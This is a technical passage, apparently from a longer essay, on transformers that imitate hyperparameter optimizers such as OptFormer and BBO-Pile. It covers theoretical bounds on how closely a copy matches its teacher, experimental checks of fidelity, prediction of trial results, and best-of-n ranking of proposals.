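Most of OptFormer's teachers make random choices, which makes the guarantee improve more slowly. Its main term shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher. If the score is a sum over trials whose range grows with T, the number of runs needed for a useful guarantee can grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, even one that can query the teacher.

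These formulas describe how the error scales, but they don't give usable numbers for a model of OptFormer's size. If each of its 250 million weights takes 32 bits, log |Π| is about 5.5 billion. With about 21 million training runs, even the formula for deterministic teachers, which is the more favourable one, only limits the gap to about 2,100, on a score that can't exceed 1. Counting weights is far too pessimistic for neural networks, but the calculation shows that we can't use the theorem to guarantee that a particular copy performs close to its teacher.

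Experiments support the scaling in some cases. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate neural-network teachers on a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, using runs of different lengths. The performance gap between imitator and teacher didn't grow with length. It did grow in a task that required the model to close a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the teacher, which needs a more complex network for longer strings.

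A Gaussian-process optimizer may be a similar case, because the calculation behind each proposal grows with the number of trials while the transformer's size stays fixed. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when the network can't represent the teacher. In the cases they construct, some network of the given kind is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the teacher, but log-loss training picks one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²H, where H is the sequence length. Ignoring constants, a best possible distance of 0.01 would become about 0.1 over 100 steps. They prove that any training objective that sums losses over steps can lead to this kind of growth. A known method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. This growth may partly explain why OptFormer copies Vizier less closely than it copies the simpler algorithms, though nobody has tested this.

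### Removing a teacher's random mistakes

A model can also beat its teacher if one samples from it differently. Suppose a teacher chooses among ten settings, picking the best one with probability 0.7 and otherwise picking one of the ten at random. It proposes the best setting 73% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A perfect copy does the same when sampled in the ordinary way, but it proposes the best setting every time if one always takes its most probable choice.

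Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, which favours the likely options. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy proposes the best setting about 98.5% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as the temperature approaches 0. The copy now beats its only teacher on the teacher's own tasks, so both claims about scores fail, although it still proposes only settings that the teacher might have proposed. Zhang and colleagues prove this improvement for any single expert whose only mistakes are uniformly random, and they also found it in chess-playing transformers.

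Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for several experts. Suppose two teachers each pick the best of the ten settings on one type of task and choose at random on the other type, and each produced half of the logs on both types. Each teacher picks the best setting 55% of the time on average. On every task, a perfect copy trained without the teachers' names gives the best setting a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. Taking the copy's most likely setting is right every time, because the good teacher always picks the best setting while the other teacher's choices are spread evenly over all ten. Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote.

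But an optimizer's randomness is often deliberate. After the toy history, hill climbing repeats the best trial, Adam at level 645, about 25.05% of the time. It proposes SGD at 645 exactly 25% of the time and each other learning rate with Adam 0.05% of the time. A perfect copy at temperature 0 would always make the most likely proposal, so it would repeat the best trial until the end, which would give no new information if the measurements have no noise. A low temperature would not change a perfect copy of random search, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power. Vizier is a better candidate for a low temperature, because some of the variation in its proposals comes from a randomized search that may miss the point with the highest upper confidence bound. Removing that variation would at best make the copy always propose that point, which is not optimal either.

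Learning a noisy teacher's intended behaviour from logs can also take a very large amount of data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a teacher that follows a good rule but, with probability η at each step, takes an action drawn from a noise distribution instead. In the worst case, the number of logged runs needed to match the clean rule grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2) for runs of H steps. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 46,000 with η = 0.1 and about 8 billion with η = 0.2. The number grows this fast because, in the worst case, an imitator can learn what the clean rule does late in a run only from runs with no earlier noisy actions, and at η = 0.1 only about one run in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without one.

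Their experiment on modular addition is close to that worst case. The task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each step, and after its first error it wrote only random symbols. Cloning from the logs and two standard methods that train on the student's own runs all learned nothing. Sriraman and colleagues' method reached perfect accuracy. In their method, the student writes out its most likely answer at each step, and the noisy teacher then labels those steps. As long as the student's run contains no errors, the teacher's labels are right at least 80% of the time, however long the run is.

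Optimization should be less fragile than this addition task, since one random trial doesn't ruin the later ones, but it is still hard to tell noise from intention. Sriraman and colleagues show that when the noise is unknown, it may be impossible to identify the clean rule from the noisy one without further assumptions. For example, a teacher that proposes SGD 20% of the time could be exploring or making mistakes, and its logs would be the same in either case.

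### What training on algorithm histories recovers

So far, the label for each history has been the proposal that the logged algorithm made. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) analyse a more general setting, in which one algorithm produces the histories and a possibly different one supplies the labels. They study in-context reinforcement learning, where a model with fixed weights improves its choices during a run by using the history in its input. Their main theorem shows that if a model minimizes the log-loss on enough data, its output for each history approaches the average of the labelling rule over all the tasks and runs consistent with that history.

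If the logged algorithm also supplies the labels, the average is simply that algorithm's own rule. This is algorithm distillation, and it is also how OptFormer learns to propose. For rewards between −1 and 1 per step, Lin and colleagues prove that the total reward of the model and that of the source algorithm differ by at most

c · T² · ( √(log(N·T/δ) / n) + √ε_real )

where c is a constant, N measures how many different policies the network can represent, and ε_real measures how far the best of them is from the source algorithm. The bound limits the difference in both directions, so a model that meets it can't be much better than its source either. More data shrink only the first term. If the source algorithm performs badly, Lin and colleagues don't expect the copy to do well, however many runs it trains on. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats this kind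 of training as behaviour cloning, whose goal is to learn an algorithm similar to the source.

Lin and colleagues also show that transformers can closely approximate some strong algorithms. One of them, LinUCB, uses an upper confidence bound, as Vizier does, but assumes that the value is a linear function of the option's features, a much simpler model than a Gaussian process. Their construction needs a number of layers that grows roughly with the square root of the run's length, so it doesn't show that one network of fixed size can handle runs of any length.

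The outcome changes if the label is the best action for the task instead of the logged one. Suppose 60% of the training functions consistent with a history have their optimum at one Adam setting and 40% at one SGD setting. The model then learns to propose the Adam setting 60% of the time and the SGD setting 40%. This is Thompson sampling, which proposes each option with the probability that it is the best. The algorithm that produced the histories doesn't need to be good, although the model may need more data if the algorithm is poor. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model trained this way can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data.

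Such a model still learns to predict labels and never receives a reward for its own proposals, but its teacher is now a labeller that has access to the answer. The model does worse than that labeller because it has only the history to work from, but it may beat every algorithm in the logs.

The method needs functions whose optimum is known. The synthetic BBOB functions qualify, but in a real tuning job we know only the best setting that somebody tried. Lin and colleagues allow for labels estimated from the whole run, but this adds an error term that depends on how closely the estimates match the true probability of each action being best.

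## Experiments that measure how closely models copy their teachers

A perfect copy of a teacher optimizer matches the teacher's average score. Researchers have measured how close trained transformers come to this in two ways. They give the model and its teacher the same history and compare what each proposes next, or they let each run its own search on the same functions and compare the best values found. Comparing proposals isolates a single decision, while comparing whole runs also includes the errors that build up from one trial to the next.

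### OptFormer and its seven teachers

Chen and colleagues made both comparisons. To compare proposals, they used a two-dimensional version of Griewank-Rosenbrock, one of the five BBOB functions they had kept out of training. After 39 trials, they plotted where each teacher would put trial 40 and where OptFormer would put it when given that teacher's name. One plot shows the density of the first coordinate, and another shows that of the second given the first.

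A good copy has to produce very different plots when given different teachers' names. BBOB coordinates run from −5 to 5, so random search should give a flat density of 0.1. Hill climbing keeps the first coordinate of its best trial half the time, so it should give a spike at that value and a flat background of 0.05 elsewhere. When hill climbing changes the first coordinate, it must leave the second exactly as it was. A model that had only learned how often each coordinate changes would get this wrong. Chen and colleagues found a good match for the seven teachers, but they judged it by eye, on one function and at one point in the run.

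To compare whole runs, Chen and colleagues used all five held-out functions, with 100 variants of each, randomized in much the same way as the training functions. OptFormer's best-so-far scores over 100 trials matched those of most teachers very closely, in both the average and the spread between runs. The spread is a useful extra check because a copy that alternated between excellent and terrible runs could still have the right average.

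Vizier was the exception, as its copy did slightly worse than the original on the Lunacek function. Chen and colleagues did not test why. One possible explanation is that Lunacek has two funnels, and an optimizer that settles into the wrong one may not get out within 100 trials, so small errors in the early proposals could hurt the result more than they would on a simple slope.

The match for grid search is weaker evidence than the others. Grid search's scores vary so much between runs that the plot of the five-function average needs an axis from −100 to 100, although the best known result scores 1. A gap of 0.1, which would be large for any other teacher, would be invisible on that plot.

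Chen and colleagues also ran the Vizier copy on 16 of Google's own tuning tasks and on 86 HPO-B tasks. It did worse than Vizier on both sets. It was about as good as, or slightly better than, another Gaussian-process optimizer, which uses the same upper-confidence-bound method with a different model of the function and was not one of the seven teachers. So an imperfect copy of a strong optimizer can beat a weaker optimizer that it wasn't trained to imitate, which doesn't conflict with any version of the teacher bound.

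### The BBO-Pile recipe

Google's tuning logs are private, so nobody outside the company can retrain OptFormer on the same data. BBO-Pile is an attempt to provide a public alternative. Klein and colleagues first described it in May 2026, revised the paper in November, and published the data, code and trained models. The dataset contains 557,100 trajectories from running six optimizers 30 times each on 3,095 tasks, with 100 trials per run. The runs took an estimated 50,595 hours of CPU time, or about five and a half minutes each.

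Two of the six optimizers, random search and regularized evolution, were also among OptFormer's teachers. The other four are versions of Bayesian optimization:

- HEBO uses a Gaussian process but transforms the inputs and outputs, to cope with uneven noise and skewed results. It then runs an evolutionary search for candidates that do well on several acquisition functions at once.
- TPE divides the past trials into a good group and a bad group, estimates how densely each group covers the search space, and proposes a point where the good group is dense compared with the bad one.
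- BORE trains a classifier to predict whether a configuration will perform well, and uses its output to score candidates.
- CQR predicts a range of possible results for each candidate, draws one value at random from each range, and proposes the candidate with the best draw.

Klein and colleagues used published tables of past results, because training a neural network for each of the 55.7 million trials would have taken far too much compute. To score a configuration that isn't in a table, they averaged the results of its nearest neighbours in the table (a k-nearest-neighbour regressor). The table below shows where the tasks come from and which ones they kept out of training.

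| Family | What the optimizer tunes | Tasks | Held-out tasks in known search spaces | Held-out search spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | Models for tabular data | 1,900 | 35 | 1, with 200 tasks |
| HPO-B | Models on OpenML datasets | 930 | 15 | 1, with 44 tasks |
| FC-Net | Fully connected networks for regression | 140 | 1 | none |
| NAS-Bench-201 | The architecture of image classifiers | 39 | 1 | none |
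| LC-Bench | Neural networks on OpenML datasets | 35 | 5 | none |
| Global optimization | Inputs to synthetic functions | 28 | none | 5, with 1 task each |
| PD1 | The training settings of neural networks | 23 | 3 | none |

The FC-Net and NAS-Bench-201 rows include 172 extra tasks that Klein and colleagues made by holding up to two hyperparameters constant, which turns one search space into many smaller ones.

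The held-out tasks allow an easier test, in which the model tunes a familiar set of hyperparameters on a new dataset, and a harder one, in which the hyperparameters are new. Klein and colleagues also left one family of tasks out of development entirely. These tasks involve tuning DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts time series, on ten datasets.

Klein and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers with the Qwen3 architecture in five sizes, from 2 million to 80 million parameters. They trained each size on several amounts of data, from 200 million to 2 billion tokens. For each combination of size and data, they tried up to 12 pairs of learning rate and batch size and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. The whole grid took about 1,872 hours on H100 GPUs. As in OptFormer, a name at the start of the input selects the optimizer to imitate. They used the standard language-model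 loss, whereas OptFormer's loss gives separators special weights.

### How fidelity rose with size and data

Klein and colleagues studied the effect of scale mainly on CQR, which does well on most of the tuning benchmarks and makes random choices that are hard to copy. They added random search to check that the models could distinguish two very different optimizers. They plotted the best value found over 100 trials, averaged over 30 runs, for the original optimizer and for the copies. They did this for three new tasks in familiar search spaces and one task in a search space the models had not seen.

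Even small models reproduced the general behaviour of both optimizers, and larger models came closer. The 2-million-parameter model did not fully match CQR on one LC-Bench task, especially in the early trials. Training on more data also improved the match. An 80-million-parameter model trained on fewer than 800 million tokens did not fully capture CQR, while models trained on more than a billion tokens matched it closely.

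The largest model, trained on 2 billion tokens, often came close to the original optimizers on new tasks in familiar search spaces and on TabRepo tasks in the unseen search space. It matched them less closely on the unseen global-optimization functions, which are standard synthetic test functions such as Branin and Eggholder. Klein and colleagues think this is because the shapes of these functions vary much more than those of the tuning tasks. Another cause may be that the training data include only 23 such functions, less than 1% of the training tasks.

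The copies also followed their teachers less closely on the DeepAR tasks. The different optimizers were still recognizable, and the copies' final results were comparable to the originals'. HEBO's results varied a lot between runs, which makes its copy harder to judge.

Klein and colleagues also compared proposals. They ran a teacher for 40 trials, gave that history to both the teacher and the model, drew 500 proposals from each, and plotted the distribution of every hyperparameter. They did this for random search, CQR, BORE and TPE on four families of tasks. The model's distributions moved closer to the teacher's during training. They did not include HEBO or regularized evolution.

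The plots show each hyperparameter separately, so they can't show whether the model combines the values correctly. A copy of hill climbing that drew each hyperparameter independently would pass this test. OptFormer's test is stronger in this respect because the plot for the second coordinate takes the first one into account.

Klein and colleagues conclude that their models can't outperform the optimizers they imitate, and they suggest further training after imitation to get past that limit. The averaging argument about perfect copies fits their data well, because every optimizer ran equally often on every task. But the experiments compare each copy only with the teacher named in the input. Since no optimizer in BBO-Pile is best on every family, a user who entered the best optimizer's name for each family could get a better average than any single teacher, even if no copy ever beat its own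 teacher.

### What the training loss guarantees

The May version of the paper fitted a power law that relates the validation loss to the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.0157. Under that law, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 3.5%. The exponents for language models are usually larger. The November version has a formula that separates model size from data:

loss per token = 0.79 + 21.4 · N^(−0.38) + 90,000 · D^(−0.71)

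N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 0.79 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If we treat it as the unavoidable loss from randomness in the runs, the other two terms add up to the excess log-loss, which limits how far a copy's average score can be from its teacher's.

The calculation below puts Klein and colleagues' formula into the bound √(excess / 2), for a score between 0 and 1. They did not do this calculation. The last column adds up the excess over 100 tokens, which is a low count for a run of 100 trials because every trial has at least one token for a setting.

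| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss per token | Excess per token | Bound on the score gap over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 200 million | 0.991 | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| 2 million | 2 billion | 0.899 | 0.109 | 2.3 |
| 80 million | 200 million | 0.926 | 0.136 | 2.6 |
| 80 million | 2 billion | 0.834 | 0.044 | 1.5 |

Most of the loss comes from the teachers' randomness and the unpredictable results, which training cannot remove. From the smallest scale to the largest, the loss falls by only 16%, but the excess over this irreducible part falls by almost 80%. This explains how fidelity could rise visibly while the loss changed little.

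The bound is useless at every scale because it exceeds 1, and two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. At the largest scale, the excess loss is about 0.04 nats per token, so the bound reaches 1 after 46 tokens, or about eight trials of the two-setting toy problem at six tokens per trial. A full run of that problem has about 600 tokens, which gives a bound of 3.6. The largest model's measured loss was 0.813, slightly better than the formula gives, but the bound over 100 tokens is still 1.07.

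Larger models would not solve this. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 over 600 tokens would require an excess of about 0.00003 nats per token. Extending the formula far beyond the range where Klein and colleagues fitted it, and dividing the excess equally between its two terms, gives an estimate of about 10 quadrillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens.

The calculation also assumes that 0.79 is the unavoidable loss. If transformers of this kind can't represent some of the teachers exactly, that constant includes part of the error, and the true excess is larger. On the other hand, the average covers every token, including the measured results, so the formula can't distinguish a model that copies the proposals poorly from one that copies them well but predicts the results poorly.

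The curves can match this closely even though the guarantee allows any difference between them, because the bound must hold for every possible score, including scores that change sharply with tiny deviations. Best-so-far accuracy is much less sensitive to them. Suppose a teacher always proposes one particular level of the toy learning rate, and its copy spreads its proposals evenly over that level and its two neighbours. The excess is log 3, about 1.1 nats per proposal, or 110 nats over 100 trials. But neighbouring levels differ by less than 1%, so the classifier would reach almost the same accuracy with any of them.

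### Different proposals with the same scores

The same example shows why matching scores do not prove matching proposals, which can also be much further apart than neighbouring levels. If SGD at one learning rate and Adam at another both reach 72% accuracy, a teacher that always proposes the SGD setting and a copy that always proposes the Adam setting will have identical curves without agreeing on a single trial. A claim about scores on this task would still hold, but the "nothing new" claim would be false, and the curves might no longer match on another task where the two settings give different results.

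Surrogate tasks, which replace real training runs with a fitted approximation, make such coincidences more likely. A nearest-neighbour average that weights neighbours equally gives the same result to all configurations that share the same neighbours. The tables behind these averages can be sparse. The documentation for the `syne_tune.blackbox_repository` package in Syne Tune, the library that also supplied BBO-Pile's teachers, lists 2,000 configurations for LC-Bench and 2,420 for DeepAR. LC-Bench has seven hyperparameters, and a grid with just three values for each would have 2,187 points. Two optimizers can therefore make noticeably different proposals and get the same score, which might not happen with real training runs.

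HPO-B, built by Pineda Arango and colleagues, has similar problems. According to the documentation of the benchmarking platform MetaBox, its tasks include huge flat regions. Chen and colleagues found that in some search spaces, the fitted function returns the same value everywhere. Every optimizer gets the same score on such a task, so even the worst possible copy matches its teacher's score.

Reporting how much the teachers differ from each other on the same tasks helps readers judge how closely a model copies them. A model that stays within 0.01 of CQR is impressive if random search is 0.2 behind CQR, but not if random search is also within 0.01. Klein and colleagues include both random search and CQR, so readers can partly make this comparison from the curves.

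The number of runs also limits how small a gap between teacher and copy a test can detect. With 30 runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs, so a true gap of less than half a standard deviation could easily go unnoticed. With 100 runs of each, as in OptFormer's tests on each held-out function, that threshold falls to a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither team reports a numerical margin within which a copy counts as equal to its teacher.

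Studies that aim to surpass the teachers often measure only scores. In *Algorithm Modelization*, for example, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained further on results beat their imitation-only model in 110 of 120 settings, but they judged both models by scores, not by how closely their proposals matched the teachers'.

### Running the teacher on the same history

A more direct check is to sample the same number of next proposals from the named teacher and the model, given the same history, and compare the two sets. Klein and colleagues did this at trial 40 with 500 draws. The proposals don't have to be evaluated, so the shape of the function doesn't affect the comparison, and a flat region that gives every proposal the same score can't hide a difference.

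The test is most informative if it uses histories from the model's own runs as well as the teacher's. The model should do best on histories like those it trained on, and compounding errors would show up only in its own runs. The tester can usually run the teacher on histories from the model's runs too, as in DAgger. But some optimizers keep internal records that the log doesn't contain, such as the state of a population, and the tester has to reconstruct them.

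The way to compare a model's proposals with its teacher's depends on whether the teacher makes random choices. For a deterministic teacher like grid search, it is enough to count how often the model makes the same proposal. For a teacher that makes random choices, two sets of proposals will differ even if both come from the teacher. For example, if hill climbing repeats its best trial 25% of the time, the share in a sample of 500 will typically be off by about two percentage points. A tester can measure this baseline difference by drawing two sets from the teacher and comparing them. The comparison should also cover whole configurations, or at least pairs of settings, to catch models that combine values wrongly.

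Similarity measures also need a baseline. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) compares the directions proposed by a learned optimizer, pretrained without reward, with those that several known methods would choose, including expected improvement and the upper confidence bound. The cosine similarities were all between 0.003 and 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction gave a similarity in the same range, so by this measure the optimizer was no closer to any of the known methods than a random direction would be. A successful copy should be clearly more similar to its own teacher than to a random direction or to the other teachers.

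For simple teachers such as random search, hill climbing and regularized evolution, the probabilities are known, so one can compute a copy's excess log-loss exactly without sampling. For random search on the toy problem, this is the copy's log-loss minus the unavoidable 7.6 nats per proposal. The calculation would replace the fitted constant of 0.79 with a known value, and it would count only the proposals, not the predicted results. Teachers like CQR don't provide their probabilities directly, so they need the sampling test. At about a second per proposal, 500 CQR draws for one history would take less than ten minutes on a CPU.

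## Experiments in which the model ranks its own proposals

OptFormer also learns to predict the result of a trial, but the imitated policy doesn't use these predictions. Chen and colleagues drew 100 proposals from that policy, used OptFormer to predict the result of each, and tried only the most promising one. On their tuning tests, this system beat Vizier, the strongest of the seven teachers, without any reward training.

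### Predicting the result of a trial

To predict a result, one appends a candidate's settings and an asterisk to the history. In the toy run, the input for Adam at a learning rate of 0.0050 would be

`831 0 * 200 | 645 1 * 800 | 924 1 *`

The next token should be the result, so the network's probabilities for the 1,000 levels form a predicted distribution of the accuracy. If most of the probability falls below level 200, the network predicts that the candidate will do worse than both earlier trials. The distribution can have any shape, whereas a plain Gaussian process always predicts a bell curve. For example, OptFormer can put half its probability on a good result and half on a failed training run, with little in between.

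Chen and colleagues compared these predictions with those of HEBO's Gaussian process model. For each test function, they drew up to 200 random trials and had both models predict the result of the last trial from the others.

| Test functions | Measure | Gaussian process | OptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tuning data | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Google's tuning data | Calibration error (lower is better) | 5.34% | 1.11% |
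| HPO-B | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | 4.03 | 6.16 |
| HPO-B | Calibration error (lower is better) | 2.39% | 1.89% |

The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the actual result. Its value depends on the units of the result, so only differences between models are meaningful. The difference of 1.29 on Google's data means that OptFormer typically assigned the actual result about 3.6 times the density that the Gaussian process did. On HPO-B the factor is about 8.4.

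Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Chen and colleagues divided each function's range into 100 equal intervals, sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, and checked whether the predictions in each group were right as often as the confidence implied. The transformer is much better calibrated than the Gaussian process on Google's data and slightly better on HPO-B.

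OptFormer predicted the test functions from Google's data better than the Gaussian process did, though these functions should have suited the Gaussian process. Chen and colleagues needed functions that they could query anywhere, so they fitted a Gaussian process to each test study and used its median. The HPO-B functions come from XGBoost, which sums decision trees and so produces step functions. A smooth Gaussian process fits steps poorly, which may explain part of the gap between the two models on HPO-B.

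The predictions look slightly better than they would in use, because the researchers set the scale from the range of all the trials, including the one to be predicted, and cut off the Gaussian process's distribution at the same limits. Both models' predictions were therefore confined to a range that contained the answer. The test doesn't measure how well the models predict candidates that might land above everything seen so far, which matter most to an optimizer. The network's raw probabilities were also too confident, so Chen and colleagues flattened them with a temperature of 1.1 on Google's data and 1.5 on HPO-B, the values that worked best on validation data.

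### Choosing among 100 proposals

Before each trial, the improved system draws 100 candidates from the imitated policy, using Vizier's name. It then computes the expected improvement (EI) of each one directly from the predicted distribution:

EI(x) = Σ (y − y⁺) · P(y | m, h, x), summed over all levels y above y⁺

Here y⁺ is the level of the best result so far, which is always 800 in live use. Suppose one candidate has a 40% chance of reaching level 900 and a 60% chance of landing at 500, while another will certainly reach 820. The first has an EI of 0.4 × 100 = 40 levels and the second has an EI of 20 levels, so the system tries the first, riskier candidate. In the toy run, one level is about 0.0036 percentage points of accuracy, so 40 levels are about 0.14 points.

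Because the scale ends at 999, the network can't predict an improvement larger than a third of the spread between the worst and best results so far. After the two toy trials, the highest accuracy it can predict is about 72.4%. The limit probably matters little later in a run, when a few bad trials have widened the spread.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches the whole space for the point with the highest expected improvement (EI), whereas OptFormer considers only the points that the imitated policy suggests. Chen and colleagues liken this to BCQ, a method that learns from recorded decisions without making new ones.

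The tests used the same 16 Google functions and 86 HPO-B functions on which the plain imitated policy had done worse than Vizier. Each function had five runs of 100 trials. When the model ranked its proposals by expected improvement (EI), the policy beat every baseline on both sets, including random search, Vizier, and another Gaussian-process optimizer. On HPO-B, the baselines also included two Gaussian-process methods from the benchmark's creators and three transfer-learning methods, which first train a model on other tasks with the same hyperparameters.

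The comparison with the transfer-learning methods is the most informative. Vizier starts each task without data from other tasks, while OptFormer had trained on studies of 1,730 HPO-B tasks, which included every search space in the test. That training probably explains some of its lead over Vizier. But OptFormer also beat the three transfer-learning methods, which could use data from related tasks too. The strongest of them, HyperBO, had a good average score but reached a given standard on a smaller share of the tasks than OptFormer did. Chen and colleagues think that tasks whose fitted function is constant hurt the performance of such methods, because they assume that all functions in a search space come from the same Gaussian process.

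The margins on HPO-B are small in absolute terms. The plotted averages lie between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is the best known result. Many HPO-B tasks are easy enough that most methods get close to that result within 100 trials.

Chen and colleagues also tested the system further from its training data. It matched or beat Vizier on most of the five BBOB functions they had kept out of training. It also did at least as well as Vizier on the image-classifier architectures of NAS-Bench-201 and on tuning the learning-rate schedule of a ResNet-50, which the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 for every trial. That last test covers a single task with ten runs, but its scores don't depend on a fitted approximation.

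These results contradict the "no better on average" version of the teacher bound only if ranking counts as imitation. The recorded proposals show what a teacher chose, while the recorded results show how the functions behave. A policy that copies the teacher's choices ignores the recorded results, whereas the ranked policy combines both with a hand-written formula. Chen and colleagues present it as a way around the limit on cloning, and the results support them.

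### Removing one part at a time

To test whether imitation still helped once the model could rank candidates, Chen and colleagues replaced the 100 imitated candidates with 100 random ones. Ranking improved random search, which a lower sampling temperature can't do, so the model's predictions help even when the candidates are poor. But ranked random candidates did worse than ranked imitated ones.

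However good its predictions are, the system can only pick a point that is among the candidates, so the quality of the candidates matters. A set of 100 random points has a 63% chance of including at least one from the best 1% of the search space, but only about a 10% chance of including one from the best 0.1%. If the imitated policy is ten times as likely as random search to propose a point from the best 0.1%, that 10% chance rises to 63%.

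In a second experiment, the researchers scored the candidates with three formulas besides EI: probability of improvement, an upper confidence bound (the level that the result has a 90% chance of staying below), and a form of Thompson sampling. This last method draws one value from each candidate's predicted distribution and picks the candidate with the highest draw. All four formulas improved on the imitated policy. EI did best, but its lead over the other three was small compared with its lead over the other optimizers. The upper confidence bound found good settings as quickly as EI at first but then levelled off, while probability of improvement and Thompson sampling were slower and kept improving. Since such different formulas all helped, most of the gain probably comes from the predictions and not from EI in particular.

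Removing the text and value ranges from the metadata made the EI version significantly worse, though still better than the plain imitated policy, which the same change had barely affected. The network apparently uses the descriptions to predict results. This makes sense, because most of the imitated algorithms follow rules that don't depend on what a setting is called, whereas knowing that a number is a learning rate on a logarithmic scale helps a lot in predicting which values will work.

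Chen and colleagues trained three more networks, each on only one of the three datasets, and tested them on HPO-B with EI. The original network, trained on all three datasets, did best, followed by the networks trained on HPO-B studies, Google's logs and synthetic functions, in that order. By the end of 100 trials, the network trained only on Google's logs had matched the best transfer-learning baseline, so what a network learns from quite different tuning jobs carries over to HPO-B.

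This last experiment is harder to interpret than the others because changing the training data changes the candidates as well as the predictions. Google's logs, for instance, don't name their algorithms, so the network trained on them had no examples labeled as Vizier's. Ranking proposals from the real Vizier would show how much of the remaining error comes from imperfect copying and how much from the predictions, but Chen and colleagues didn't try this.

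### How far ranking can move the policy

Ranking can raise the probability of a proposal by only a limited factor. Let S be any set of proposals, and let p be the probability that one draw from the imitated policy falls in S. The ranked policy can propose something in S only if at least one of its M draws falls there, so

q(S | h) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^M ≤ M · p

where q is the ranked policy. The limit holds for any way of scoring the candidates, accurate or not, as long as the system draws them independently and proposes one of them. With 100 candidates, a set with a probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 9.5%, and a set with a probability of zero stays at zero.

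There is no such limit on how far a probability can fall. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study the same procedure in language models, where a program draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. When no two answers have the same score, the exact probability of choosing x is

q(x) = F(x)^M − F⁻(x)^M

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose that the imitated policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 proposals. With M = 100, the system picks the top-scoring one 63% of the time, the next 23% and the one after that 8.5%. It practically never picks anything from the lower half.

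To measure the overall change, replace each proposal x by its rank u, the fraction of the imitated policy's proposals that score below it. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of M draws lies below u only if all M do, which has probability u^M, so the rank of the chosen proposal has density M · u^(M−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ranked policy from the imitated one is then

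∫₀¹ M u^(M−1) · log(M u^(M−1)) du = log M − (M − 1)/M

This calculation assumes that each proposal has a tiny probability and that there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely outcomes. Always getting the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and drawing more candidates cannot raise it further. If the copy in the toy run were split evenly between SGD and Adam, ranking could shift that choice by at most 0.69 nats.

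| Candidates | Largest factor | Bound on the divergence (nats) | Chance of picking from the top-scoring 1% | Chance of outscoring a single draw, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 63% | 99% |

The last column is the bound M/(M + 1) from Beirami and colleagues. It applies to the ranker's own scores, so a higher value means better results only if the ranker's predictions are right. Four candidates give most of the possible advantage over a single draw, but finding the rare excellent proposals takes many more.

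The divergence is much larger when averaged over the imitated policy's proposals instead of the ranked policy's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds this reverse divergence by M − 1 − log M, which is about 94 nats for M = 100 candidates. The bound is so large because many proposals that are common under the imitated policy are very rare under the ranked policy.

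If each step can raise a probability by a factor of M, then T steps can raise the probability of a particular run by a factor of M^T, which is 10^200 for 100 trials with 100 candidates each. The divergences add up over the 100 trials to at most 362 nats with 100 candidates and 64 nats with four. The imitation theory's bound on the score gap, √(divergence / 2), no longer limits the gap once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The maximum divergence passes 2 nats on the first trial with 100 candidates and on the fourth trial with four.

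Random search illustrates how much ranking can improve scores. Suppose a model imitates random search perfectly, ranks 100 proposals per trial, and always predicts their results correctly. Each trial then tests the best of 100 random points, so a run of 100 trials finds the best of 10,000. The ranked policy performs like random search with 100 times as many evaluations, even though it only makes proposals that random search could have made. If the predictions are systematically wrong, ranking can pick the worst of the 100 every time.

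The factor restricts rare proposals. If the imitated policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making some kind of proposal after any history, the ranked policy has at most a one-in-10,000 chance per trial, and at most a 1% chance over 100 trials. Quantilizers, a proposed design for safer AI systems, rely on a similar limit. But the limit here is relative to the network's copy of the teacher, which has errors. If the network gives a 0.1% probability to a proposal that the teacher would never make, ranking will raise that to 9.5% if the network wrongly predicts an excellent result. Ranking therefore limits how far the system departs from the imitated proposals, but it puts no useful limit on the score.

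### Planning several trials ahead

EI doesn't account for how a trial's result could help choose later trials. Planning methods try to do so by simulating the next few trials. With a Gaussian process this takes a lot of computation, since the model has to be refitted after each simulated result and the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of trials simulated. Most such methods look only one or two trials ahead.

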